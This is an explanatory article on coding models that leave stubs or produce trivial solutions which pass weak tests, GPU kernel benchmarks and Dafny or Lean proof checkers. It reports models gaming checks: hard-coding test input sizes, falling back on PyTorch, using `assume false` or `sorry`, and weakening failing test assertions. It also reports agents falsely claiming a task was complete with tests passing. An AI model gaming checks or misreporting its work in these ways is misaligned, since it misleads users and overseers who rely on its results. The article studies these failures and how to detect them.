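Stubs are also common when a model lacks the skill or the information to write the function. Mahmud and colleagues' models lacked both. They had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they were given excerpts of the requirements without the design that a programmer would normally have. The prompt also told them not to add `#include` lines, which C++ programs use to bring in libraries. A model asked to write a function that looks up a voucher in a database has little to work with under those conditions.

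The models' stub rate was 27.8% under the plain prompt and similar when the prompt asked for "secure, robust, and defensive" code, although the second prompt more than doubled how often their explanations discussed validation, resource handling and threats. The study doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of the vague requirements. Doing so would require testing a larger model on the same excerpts.

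### When a banned marker returns in another form

Forbidding `TODO` comments does not always stop a model from leaving placeholders. *ATHENA* (Beason, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool made at Apple that uses GPT-4o to write iPhone apps with several screens. After the researchers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) to suppress `TODO` comments, the model began to insert other placeholder comments where the code for moving between screens should have been.

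They then generated ten apps and counted the faults. Every app had at least one navigation error, and the vast majority of the 40 navigation errors were these comments. A search for `TODO` would have missed any comments that didn't use the word.

The apps also had 73 compilation errors, which were easier to notice because they stop an app from building. An app with a placeholder comment builds normally, and the fault appears only when someone taps a button and nothing happens. The navigation errors also took more editing to fix, averaging 52 lines added and 38 removed per app, compared with 17 and 16 for the compilation errors. Beason and colleagues still considered the navigation errors easy to fix, since much of the surrounding code was already there.

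Beason and colleagues don't compare the number of gaps before and after the ban, so the ban may have removed some gaps and relabelled others. They suggest that the model had seen too little SwiftUI, Apple's language for app screens, in training. Length may also have contributed, because a single request produced the whole app, which averaged about 515 lines. But they got more errors when they requested the screens separately. Splitting a job helps only if each part receives enough information about the others, which is why Liu and colleagues' tool supplies declarations with every function.

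Bans on placeholders also affect research data. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) uses about 10,000 Python solutions that models wrote under a prompt prohibiting `TODO` comments, `NotImplementedError` and a plain `pass`. A low stub rate in such a collection would partly reflect the prompt, so it would not show how often the same models leave stubs without the ban.

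### How often do coding agents leave stubs in 2026?

Good figures for the leading coding agents are hard to find. The high rates published in 2026 come mostly from small or inexpensive models, such as those in Mahmud and colleagues' study. Qwen3-Coder also gave empty or partial answers, so the problem isn't confined to very small models, but those answers include incomplete work as well as stubs.

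Patel and colleagues come closest to testing strong agents. They had agents running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 2.5 restore deleted function bodies. They kept a restored version only if it passed every test that the original code had passed and did not already fix the bug or add the feature assigned for the next step. A large majority of tasks passed this filter, so the agents usually restored the bodies well enough to pass the tests.

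Any stubs that passed the filter would have to be in code that the tests didn't check, so a count made after filtering would be lower than the rate in ordinary work. The rate probably depends heavily on the job. An agent restoring a few functions in a well-tested project has clear targets and quick feedback, while an agent writing a large new program with few tests has neither.

A separate issue is whether an agent admits that its code is unfinished. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested this with nine models. Their 432 coding tasks use functions from 16 Python projects, and the researchers put a fault into the starting code of each one:

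- in 38 tasks, the function contains only a `TODO` comment and `raise NotImplementedError`;
- in 39, the file holds a working version under another name, but the function that other code calls is a stub that doesn't use it;
- in 110, an expression or condition is wrong;
- in 245, the function returns the wrong thing, such as one that does all its work and then returns `None`.

The stubs are therefore part of the test, and the agents didn't write them. The disconnected functions are a useful case because the algorithm is already in the file, so the difficulty of writing it can't explain why an agent leaves such a stub in place.

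The agent inspects the code, makes changes, runs the tests it can see and writes a report. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, labels the report deceptive only if it contradicts something the agent had already observed. Failing to finish doesn't count as deception if the agent admits it in the report. Each task has a neutral version and a version with added pressure, rewards, weak oversight or conflicting goals.

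With neutral instructions, the rate of deceptive reports averaged 9.7% across the nine models, ranging from 1.6% for GPT 5.6-Sol to 22.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. With the added conditions, the average was 37.3%, ranging from 10.65% for GLM 5.3-Flash to 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures combine all four kinds of fault, so they don't measure how often agents misreport stubs in particular. They also don't measure how often agents leave stubs, since an agent can leave a stub and report it honestly.

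The code itself may reveal little, as one example shows. In a function from the web framework Tornado, two branches were the wrong way round. Working under pressure, Claude Opus 5 identified the fault and described the correct fix, but left the file unchanged and reported that the task was complete and all tests were passing. The visible tests did pass, because they never reached the faulty case. Under neutral instructions, the agent also left the code unchanged, but it reported that the fix had not been implemented, which would have led someone to fix it.

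The pressure in that example was heavy, because the instructions said that an accurate report of unmodified code might bring a penalty. The neutral rates are a better guide to everyday use, though an average of nearly one misleading report in ten is still high.

### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if it stops the program or otherwise draws attention to itself, and silent if the program carries on with a wrong result. Many programmers prefer an explicit stub to an invented answer for this reason. Suppose an online shop adds a shipping charge to the price of an order:

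```python
def total(order):
    return order.price + shipping(order)
```

The price is 40 and the correct charge is 6. The result depends on what the model wrote in `shipping`:

| Body of `shipping` | Result of `total` |
|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 46 |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | The program stops and points to `shipping` |
| `pass` | The program stops with a type error and points to the addition in `total` |
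| `return 0` | 40 |

The stub that raises an error identifies the missing function. With `pass`, the program still stops, but the error message points to the wrong function. With `return 0`, the shop loses 6 on every order until somebody checks the accounts. A comment beside the zero would help a person reading the code but wouldn't change what the program does.

In *A-JIT*, Marron and Barr (2026) propose that programming languages support explicit gaps. They give the example of a user who asks a spreadsheet assistant for submissions not received by August 24. The request doesn't specify a time zone or whether August 24 itself counts. They argue that today's agents simply make an assumption. In Bosque, a language that Marron designed, an agent could instead write a *hole*, a marker for missing code that the language recognises. Programmers can attach conditions and examples to a hole, and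 the system can prompt for the missing answer when the program reaches it. Lean's `sorry` plays a similar role for missing proofs. Marron and Barr don't measure whether agents would use holes at the right times.

Preferring stubs has drawbacks. A stub that raises an error does so only when something calls it, so one in a rarely used function can go unnoticed for months. Other code may also catch the error and continue, since Python treats `NotImplementedError` like most other exceptions. A user who asked for a working program still has to write the missing part. If the model could have written it, an honest attempt would have been more useful, even with some mistakes.

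A stub is therefore most justified when the model lacks the information or ability to do the work and its report lists what is missing. Benchmarks give no credit for such a stub, but an invented value occasionally earns credit by being right.

Agents that keep revising their code until it runs may also replace visible errors with hidden ones. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined tests written by DeepSeek, on its own and inside three coding agents. The tests used mock objects, which stand in for real parts of a program and record how other code uses them. Missing or incorrect checks on these objects were the main problem in the agents' faulty tests, making up 66.67% of the errors in Java and 81.54% in Python. Agents often got rid of a run-time failure by weakening or deleting the check that caused it, so the test ran but no longer checked what it was supposed to.

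Code without stubs can still contain silent errors. Allamanis and Yin looked for inputs on which their models' solutions behaved differently from a reference solution. They found a significant difference in 24.3% of the solutions that passed the benchmark's own tests, or an estimated 18.7% after allowing for mistakes in judging which differences mattered. The figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, because they asked some models to write as a "careless" or "incompetent" programmer to get varied answers.

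Differences that tests miss can also make later work harder. In Patel and colleagues' study, agents had to fix a bug or add a feature, starting from either the original human code or a version that an agent had restored. Both versions had passed the same tests. Agents did worse with the restored code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. Small changes in how the restored code validated inputs and handled errors were among the clearest predictors of failure.

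## Why do programs that do no work pass?

A program that does no work passes when the verifier happens to accept its output. Tests check only the outputs for a chosen set of inputs, and numerical tests also allow a margin of error. If the correct answers are small enough, or the inputs are too similar, a program can skip the calculation and still pass. Proof checkers allow no rounding error, but they can still accept a valid proof of a trivial statement.

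The best-documented cases involve GPU kernels. Each of the 250 tasks in KernelBench gives a model a short program written with the neural network library PyTorch. The model then writes a replacement that uses its own kernel, must produce the same output, and should run faster. Skipping the calculation is the easiest way to run faster, so programs that do no work can get the best scores if the output check is weak.

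### How an array of zeros passes

KernelBench compares the two outputs number by number, using a PyTorch function called `allclose`. If y is a number in the correct output and ŷ is the matching number from the new kernel, the pair passes when

|y − ŷ| ≤ a + r × |ŷ|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and r is the relative tolerance. KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and to 0.01 for the less precise 16-bit formats. Some margin is necessary because a correct kernel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

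If a kernel returns only zeros, ŷ is 0 and the relative part disappears, which leaves |y| ≤ a. The zeros therefore pass whenever no correct value is larger than the absolute tolerance. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked 60 KernelBench tasks and found four where this happens:

| Task | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
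|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row in this task has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. That is about 40 times smaller than the stricter tolerance and 4,000 times smaller than the looser one.

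Two kernels written by models passed the softmax test at the looser tolerance. Neither returned only zeros, but one filled in just 0.3% of its output, so its rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1. The benchmark scored it as 283 times faster than PyTorch, and Agarwal and colleagues investigated only because that speed is physically impossible for this operation.

The other kernel did real work but calculated the wrong thing. It split each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so each row added up to 384, the number of chunks, instead of 1. The researchers treated it as their best result for two days because its speedup of 1.741× was plausible. Its output values averaged about 0.001, so the stricter tolerance would have rejected it.

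Agarwal and colleagues sampled these kernels from finished models and did not train any themselves. They used a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Nothing in the study rewarded the models for exploiting the test, though their earlier training may have rewarded similar code. Drawing more samples also gives such accidents more chances to occur.

An ordinary bug can have the same effect. Wafer, a start-up, describes a kernel that an AI agent wrote for an AMD chip. The kernel requested 256 bytes more of the chip's fast memory than was available, but the system ran it anyway, and it returned garbage in 0.02 milliseconds. The task ended with a softmax over 16,384 values, whose outputs average about 0.00006, so the garbage passed a check with a tolerance of 0.001.

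### Better numerical checks

Agarwal and colleagues propose three checks to replace the fixed tolerance:

- **Relative error:** the size of the whole error, ‖ŷ − y‖, must be less than 2% of the size of the correct output, ‖y‖. The size of an array here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The largest single error must also be less than 5% of the largest correct value.
- **Share of output written:** the kernel must fill in about as much of its output as the correct answer requires.
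- **Known properties:** the output must have any property that the operation guarantees, such as softmax rows that add up to 1.

An array of zeros has a relative error of ‖y‖ / ‖y‖, or 100%, however small the correct values are. The chunked softmax fails by a much larger margin because its values are about 384 times too large.

The check on written output must allow for correct kernels that leave part of the output unwritten. One correct kernel for multiplying triangular matrices wrote only 50.01% of its output, because the rest of the answer is zero. Agarwal and colleagues state that any one of their three checks catches both faulty softmax kernels. That seems doubtful for the check on written output, since rows that add up to 384 imply that the chunked kernel wrote to every chunk.

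Lowering the tolerance would reject many correct kernels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *KernelBench-Verified* that rounding in long sums can make a correct kernel differ from PyTorch by as much as 0.0006. When they tested the same code with a tolerance of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speed on solved tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, because the rejected kernels were mostly slow.

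Benchmark designers can also choose data that gives larger answers. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks for recommender systems. In their first draft, the largest correct value in one task was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 0.01. After they rescaled the data, the smallest margin on any task was 38.9 times the tolerance.

None of these changes helps if zero is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose output is always zero. In one, a step replaces every positive number with zero and the next step does the same to every negative number. GPT-5.5 wrote programs that simply return zeros for all three tasks, and they ran 34 to 235 times faster than PyTorch. These programs are trivial but correct, and a good programmer might write the same thing. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks because the fault lies in them, not in the programs.

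METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also removed KernelBench tasks when it used the benchmark for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). Its quality filters removed 43 tasks, partly because of the tasks' outputs, according to Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*.

### Inputs that hide missing work

A program can also pass because the test inputs never require the part that it skips. One KernelBench task asks for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5's answer, in outline, was:

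```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.size(0) == 4096 and x.size(1) == 393216:
        return x
    return relu_kernel(x)
```

When an input had the exact dimensions of the test input, the program returned it unchanged, which scored a speedup of 374×. It sent inputs of any other size to a working kernel.

A stricter tolerance wouldn't catch this program, because its output on the test is exactly right. Zhang and colleagues instead ran each kernel on the original test inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. On the negated inputs, the ReLU program returned negative numbers where it should have returned zeros. Keeping the dimensions the same mattered, because an input of a different size would have gone to the working kernel.

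For 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed on one of the four versions. The 14% is not a rate of trivial programs, because some of these kernels did the work but inaccurately. One, for example, used a formula for variance that loses precision when the inputs are very large or very small.

New inputs don't fix a loose tolerance either. Softmax outputs remain tiny on all four versions because each row adds up to 1, so an array of zeros would still pass the task at the tolerance of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues use. A good test needs both varied inputs and an error measure that accounts for the size of the answers.

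#### The audit of fast kernels

After these tests, 453 kernels were still correct and faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read each kernel's code and look for shortcuts.

| Flagged by | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Neither judge | 405 |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 |
| Both judges | 6 |

The researchers then reviewed the six kernels that both judges had flagged. They cleared two, which had only fixed the length of a loop to match the dimensions in the task. That is normal practice in kernel programming. They classed the other four, or 0.9% of the 453, as genuine exploits:

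- a kernel that paired predictions with the wrong targets when it calculated an average error;
- a kernel that stopped calculating a running product once it reached zero;
- a kernel that used a constant in place of a calculated scaling factor;
- a program that started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers.

Only the kernel with the wrong targets is clearly incorrect on ordinary inputs. The task gives each column of predictions its own target, but the kernel gave one to each row. Suppose the predictions are 0.2 and 0.8 in one row and 0.4 and 0.6 in the next, and the targets are 1 and −1. The error for each prediction is 1 minus the prediction times its target. The correct average error is 1.2, but the kernel would give 1.0. The real test averages more than a billion random values, and the two results then agree to within the tolerance.

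The other three are more debatable. A running product that reaches zero stays at zero unless an infinite or invalid number follows. The constant is correct unless one of the network's clusters is empty. The original recurrent network starts from new random numbers on each run, so it has no single correct output. Using the constant and starting the recurrent network from zeros each replaced only a small step, but the running-product kernel skipped nearly all of its multiplications. Each row has 32,768 numbers, and the product rounded to zero within about the first 150.

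But the audit probably missed some wrong kernels. Zhang and colleagues say the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance, but they don't count them as exploits.

#### Removing the test inputs from the prompt

KernelBench's standard prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so a model can see the inputs' dimensions and that the inputs are all positive. For the four tasks with exploits, Zhang and colleagues removed this code and the exact dimensions, then had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels contained the earlier exploit.

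That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers don't report sampling new kernels from the original prompt for comparison, and those might also have been free of the exploits. Hiding the dimensions can also prevent legitimate optimizations. One legitimate kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly because GPT-5.5 could write it for a loop that would always run 64 times. Zhang and colleagues did not extend the method to the whole benchmark because each task needs a handwritten description to replace the missing code.

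### Kernels that leave the work to PyTorch

A program can also pass by calling the PyTorch function it was supposed to replace. Its output is then correct for every input, so no test of the output can catch it, even though the task was to write a new kernel.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) describe six forms of this behaviour in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*. They were training GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs and the training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The table lists the six forms and which of two automatic checks should catch each one, based on how the checks work and assuming that the program has no other kernel.

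| Form | What the program does | Kernel is reachable | Kernel actually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch and has no kernel of its own | caught | caught |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | caught | caught |
| Ghost optimisation | Calls its kernel only under a condition that is never met | missed | caught |
| Identity kernel | Gets the answer from PyTorch, then copies it with a kernel | missed | missed |
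| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | missed | missed |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores the result | missed | missed |

Tehrani and colleagues use the reachability check, which starts at the program's entry point, follows every name the code mentions, and requires at least one of them to be a kernel. The check doesn't test whether a condition can ever be true, so a ghost optimisation passes. For the remaining forms, they use GPT-5 as a judge, with a prompt that lists the known tricks. They don't report how often each form occurred.

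*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the other check, which records the kernels that run and rejects the program if none do. During the training of a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of its programs that failed this check fell from about 20% to about 3% on KernelBench's second level, where each task combines several operations.

#### Lazy optimisation

A kernel may run and do real work but contribute almost nothing. *Dr. Kernel* uses the term *lazy optimisation* for correct code that avoids the part that would make a difference. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of GPU running time. In a better program, the model's kernels accounted for 86.15%.

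The reward used in training was partly the cause. A wrong program scored 0, and a correct one scored 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. A lazy program that ran at PyTorch's speed therefore scored 2, while a more ambitious one that ran 1.2 times as fast scored only 2.2 and was more likely to be wrong.

Liu, Xu and colleagues added the kernels' share of the running time to the reward. With the shares from the two examples, the lazy program would still score about 2, but the ambitious one would score about 3.06. They also discarded every training sample with a share below 30%, and some of those between 30% and 40%. Together, these changes substantially increased the proportion of programs that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

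The share of running time is an imperfect measure, because a slow kernel takes up more of the time than a fast one. The speedup term in the reward is meant to offset this. Leaving an operation to PyTorch can also be sensible. Even the better program left a convolution to PyTorch, whose version experts have already tuned heavily.

Lazy optimisation distorts scores in a similar way to degenerate output, though it isn't strictly degenerate because the program as a whole gives correct results. AutoTriton, an earlier model, wrote programs at least as fast as PyTorch in 30.6% of samples on the second level, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

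### Kevin's filters

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained *Kevin*, a model that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programming. To stop it from relying on PyTorch during training, they gave a score of zero to any program that contained certain words. The table shows the trick each word filter targets and some legitimate code it could also reject.

| Banned text | Trick | Legitimate code at risk |
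|---|---|---|
| `torch.nn` | Copying the PyTorch version | Storing a network's weights with `torch.nn.Parameter` |
| `try`, `except` | Trying a faulty kernel, then falling back on PyTorch | Freeing memory after an error, or giving a clearer error message |
| `pass` | Inheriting the whole original program | Defining a custom error type with an empty body |

The ban on `pass` isn't aimed at placeholder bodies. The trick it targets looks like this:

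```python
class ModelNew(Model):
    pass
```

`Model` is the original PyTorch program. The new class inherits all of its code, so it works correctly even though its body contains only `pass`. Replacing `pass` with a docstring would have the same effect and get past the filter. If the filter searches the raw text, it would also reject a sound kernel with a comment such as "second pass over the data".

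The `torch.nn` filter must be narrower than its description, because the prompt allows `torch.nn.Parameter` and Baronio and colleagues present a successful program that uses it. They don't report how many sound programs the filters rejected. The number was probably small, since a short CUDA kernel seldom needs exception handling. The same filters would be unusable for most other software, which often has to handle missing files and failed connections.

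Baronio and colleagues also fixed a flaw that let a kernel pass with part of its output missing. KernelBench ran the original program first, so the new kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it. They removed the problem by running the new kernel first.

Their explanation of why the tricks spread during training also applies outside GPU programming. In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and a wrong one scored 0. Training then adjusted the model according to each program's advantage:

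advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose that 15 of 16 programs fail and the other scores 1.3 by falling back on PyTorch. The average is about 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so the fallback's advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the programs had scored 1.3, each of those eight would have had an advantage of only 1. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on tasks that the model can't otherwise solve. Baronio and colleagues found that smaller models often used tricks, and switching to a stronger model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

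### Errors that turn into default values

In everyday code, the closest equivalent is an exception handler that returns a default value, which turns a loud failure into a silent one. Here is a version of the shipping function from the online shop:

```python
def shipping(order):
    try:
        return RATES[order.region] * order.weight
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Suppose the shop's orders store the region under the name `zone`. Then `order.region` causes an error on every call, the handler catches it, and the function always returns 0. The program is trivial, but a rule that checks for empty or constant bodies would miss it because it contains a sensible calculation. Without the handler, the first order would have stopped the program with an error message mentioning `region`.

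A test would pass if it checked only whether the order total is a number, or if it used an order with free shipping. A test that uses an order with a known shipping charge of 6 would fail.

Some defaults are reasonable. A website can show a grey outline if a user's photo is missing, because nobody will mistake the outline for the photo. But a default shipping charge of 0 looks like a real charge.

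#### Does training against crashes cause this?

Some programmers blame reinforcement learning for these handlers. A program that crashes fails its test, unless the test expects an error, while one that catches the error and returns a default may pass if the test is weak or the default happens to be right. If training gives the same score to a crash and a wrong answer, adding a handler can raise the score and will rarely lower it.

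The argument is plausible, and the *Kevin* paper supports part of it. Baronio and colleagues saw models wrap faulty kernels in `try` and `except`, and their scoring rewarded this until they banned it. But those handlers called PyTorch and returned the right answer rather than an invented default. The paper also doesn't report how common handlers were before and after training.

The evidence from everyday programming is weaker. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that makes risk models for lenders, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026 that recent models such as GPT-5 often avoid crashes by removing safety checks or creating fake output in the expected format (quoted in birdwatcher, 2026).

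Twiss also asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks, according to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026). The test was small, and the models differ in many ways besides their training against crashes. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.

There are other possible causes. Human programmers also write handlers that hide errors, so models can learn the habit from public code. Users often ask for programs that don't crash. An agent that runs its own code can also hide an error during a single session, without further training, as the agents in *Executable but Unfaithful* did when they weakened failing checks.

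A direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks. For one copy, some tests would supply missing or invalid data and require the program to raise an error. If that copy wrote fewer error handlers that return default values than the other, the scoring would be at least part of the cause.

Developers can already use such tests on finished code. For the shop, one test could request shipping to a region that doesn't exist and require an error. The function above would fail this test because it would return 0.

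## What do empty solutions look like when code must be proved correct?

To produce formally verified code, a model must write a program and prove that it is correct. A *specification* defines in precise logical terms what the program must do. A *proof checker* checks whether the proof covers every allowed input, whereas tests cover only a few. Empty solutions take two main forms. The model can leave a gap where the proof should be, or it can give a valid proof that a trivial program meets a specification that requires too little.

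Much of the research uses Dafny or Lean. Dafny resembles an ordinary programming language. Its specifications put conditions on the input after `requires` and conditions on the output after `ensures`, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code satisfies the specification. In Lean, the author writes the steps of the proof and Lean checks them. Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking.

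### Gaps that the checker accepts

Both languages let an author leave part of a proof for later. In Lean, the placeholder is `sorry`, and it works even for a false theorem:

```lean
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

Lean compiles this file and only warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. The command `admit` has the same effect. `sorry` can also replace a function's code, like `unimplemented!()` in Rust.

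In Dafny, `assume` tells the solver to treat a statement as true without proof. This method, adapted from an example by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, should add the whole numbers from 0 to n:

```dafny
method AddUpTo(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures 2 * total == n * (n + 1)
{
  assume false;
  total := 0;
}
```

In logic, every statement follows from a false one. Once the solver has assumed `false`, it can prove that 2 × 0 equals n(n + 1), so the method verifies even though it would return 0 instead of 10 for n = 4. A version without that assumption needs a loop and an *invariant*, a fact about the running total that holds on every pass.

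A program can have real content even when its proof contains `sorry`. In one example from *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a full formula for the matrix that solves an optimisation problem, then put `sorry` where the proof should have been. The formula may be wrong, but it is a real attempt. A count of `sorry` therefore measures unfinished proofs as well as missing code.

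### Weak specifications

A complete proof can still be worthless if the specification is too weak. Suppose that the task is to sort a list, and the specification says only that the output must be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The condition says that no number in the output is larger than a later one. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it satisfies the condition, and Dafny accepts the method without any `assume`. The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers in any order:

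```dafny
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

The table shows why the specification needs both conditions.

| Output for `[3, 1, 2]` | In order | Permutation of the input |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | yes | no |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | no | yes |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | yes | yes |

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, found a real case of the empty-list solution. The task, written in Lean, was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order and, for every number x:

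x is in the output ⇔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the output)

A model returned `[]` and proved that it satisfied this specification. No x is in the empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides are always false and therefore agree. The count is on the wrong side, so for the input `[5, 3, 5]`, the specification accepts `[3]`, `[5]` and `[]` as well as `[3, 5]`. It should have required the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, and separately required each to occur once.

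The same file contained a test in a comment, with `[0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]` as the expected output. The proof checker accepted the program that returned an empty list, but running this test would have caught the error.

The benchmark's specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers, is weaker still. It fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it. Models make similar mistakes when they write specifications themselves. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found model-written specifications that accepted wrong outputs, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor when the task asked for pairs without one.

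### How often do models leave `sorry`?

Yang and colleagues classified 3,189 error messages from Lean code written by DeepSeek-R1. They attributed 487 of them (15.2%) to incomplete code marked with `sorry` or `submit`. The largest group, 47.3%, came from references to theorems or definitions that don't exist.

The paper describes the 15.2% as a share of outputs, but the sample consisted of error messages, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the model's answers had a placeholder. Placeholders appeared even though the benchmark's prompt explicitly banned `sorry`, so an instruction may not be enough to prevent them. The problems were also very hard for the models of the time, and none of the five models in the main comparison solved more than 6% of the 200 problems in 16 attempts.

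*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on 100 theorems. Half came from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and half from miniCTX, where the proofs depend on definitions earlier in the file. The models had to prove given theorems, not write programs. The study's "generation" category covers answers that used `sorry` or `admit`, were empty, or never arrived because the request failed.

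| Model | "Generation" failures as a share of all its failures |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.7% |

The high figures have different causes. The totals for Nemotron, Qwen and DeepSeek include empty answers returned when the model ran past its token limit. Most of Opus's total comes from the placeholders `sorry` and `admit`. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely left placeholders and usually attempted a complete proof, even if it was wrong.

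Opus still has a higher rate of "generation" failures than GPT 5.4 when they are measured as a share of all attempts instead of failed ones. On miniCTX, Opus failed all 32 attempts at 18 of the 50 theorems, which makes 576 failures. Each model made at most 6,400 attempts in the whole study, so Opus failed at least 9% of the time, and its "generation" failures were at least 2.4% of its attempts. For GPT 5.4, they were at most 0.7%.

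Opus used `sorry` often but was one of the two best models in the study, so frequent use was not a sign of a weak model. The prompt asked for a full proof but didn't mention `sorry`.

A model that writes placeholders in some samples can still solve the theorem in others. For 12 of the 14 models, pass@k rose as the number of samples grew from 1 to 32. It stayed flat for the other two, both versions of Goedel-Prover, a model trained specially for Lean. Klingner and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the answers, probably because the temperature setting of 0.5 was not applied properly. If all 32 proofs of a theorem are the same, extra samples add nothing. The flat results are therefore poor evidence about whether more samples could help these models.

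### Rules for accepting a proof

The checker alone would accept some empty solutions, so benchmarks add their own rules. DafnyBench gives a model 782 programs with their invariants and other proof hints removed, and the model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to verify each program. According to Breen and colleagues, a solution counts only if it verifies, leaves the `requires` and `ensures` clauses unchanged, and avoids shortcuts such as `assume false`.

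*AxDafny* is a system in which a model writes both the program and its proof. Breen and colleagues tested it on DafnyBench and on 250 competition problems that they translated into Dafny. For those problems, a solution must also leave the supplied definitions and functions unchanged. The system checks for six kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Why Dafny would accept it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| `assume false` | Anything follows from a false statement | Text search |
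| `{:verify false}` | It turns off verification | Text search |
| `{:axiom}` | It marks a claim as true without proof | Text search |
| `{:extern}` | Dafny trusts code that is defined elsewhere | Text search |
| Removing an `ensures` clause | There is less to prove | Comparison with the original clauses |
| Redefining a condition as always true | Every output satisfies it | Reviewer model |

The last shortcut is hard to catch by comparing clauses. If a specification says `ensures IsSorted(ys)`, a model could leave that line unchanged and change the definition of `IsSorted` so that it is true of every list.

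The comparison requires every original clause but allows new ones, because helper functions need their own specifications. A model could keep every clause and add `requires false` to the main method. No input would then be allowed, so any body would verify. The benchmark forbids changing the specification, but the comparison as described would not detect this addition.

The reviewer model is less risky here than a judge model that replaces tests, because it can reject a program that Dafny has accepted but can't approve one that Dafny has rejected. At worst, it misses a shortcut or rejects a sound solution.

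As a simpler safeguard, Klingner and colleagues took only the proof from each answer and attached it to the original theorem, so changes to the theorem had no effect. This guards against cases like one in *LiveFMBench* (2026), where a model altered the assertions it was supposed to prove and passed the verifier.

### Auditing the specifications

None of these rules helps if the original specification is faulty. Bursuc and colleagues checked their own benchmark of 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). Language models had translated many of them from other languages or from plain English.

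The audit also found placeholders in the specifications. Of the 677 Dafny files based on APPS, a set of Python problems, 36 contained default values. In one Verus file, a function that should split text into lines always returned the single line "dummy". The original Dafny file did not define that function, and the model that translated it into Verus added the placeholder body.

Of the 62 Lean files on arithmetic with very large numbers, 49 had `sorry` in a definition that came with the task. A specification that relies on such a definition doesn't fully determine what the program must compute. Some of the 49 files probably repeat the same mistake, because all 62 tasks are variations on 13 functions. Only three of the 676 Lean files based on APPS had this fault.

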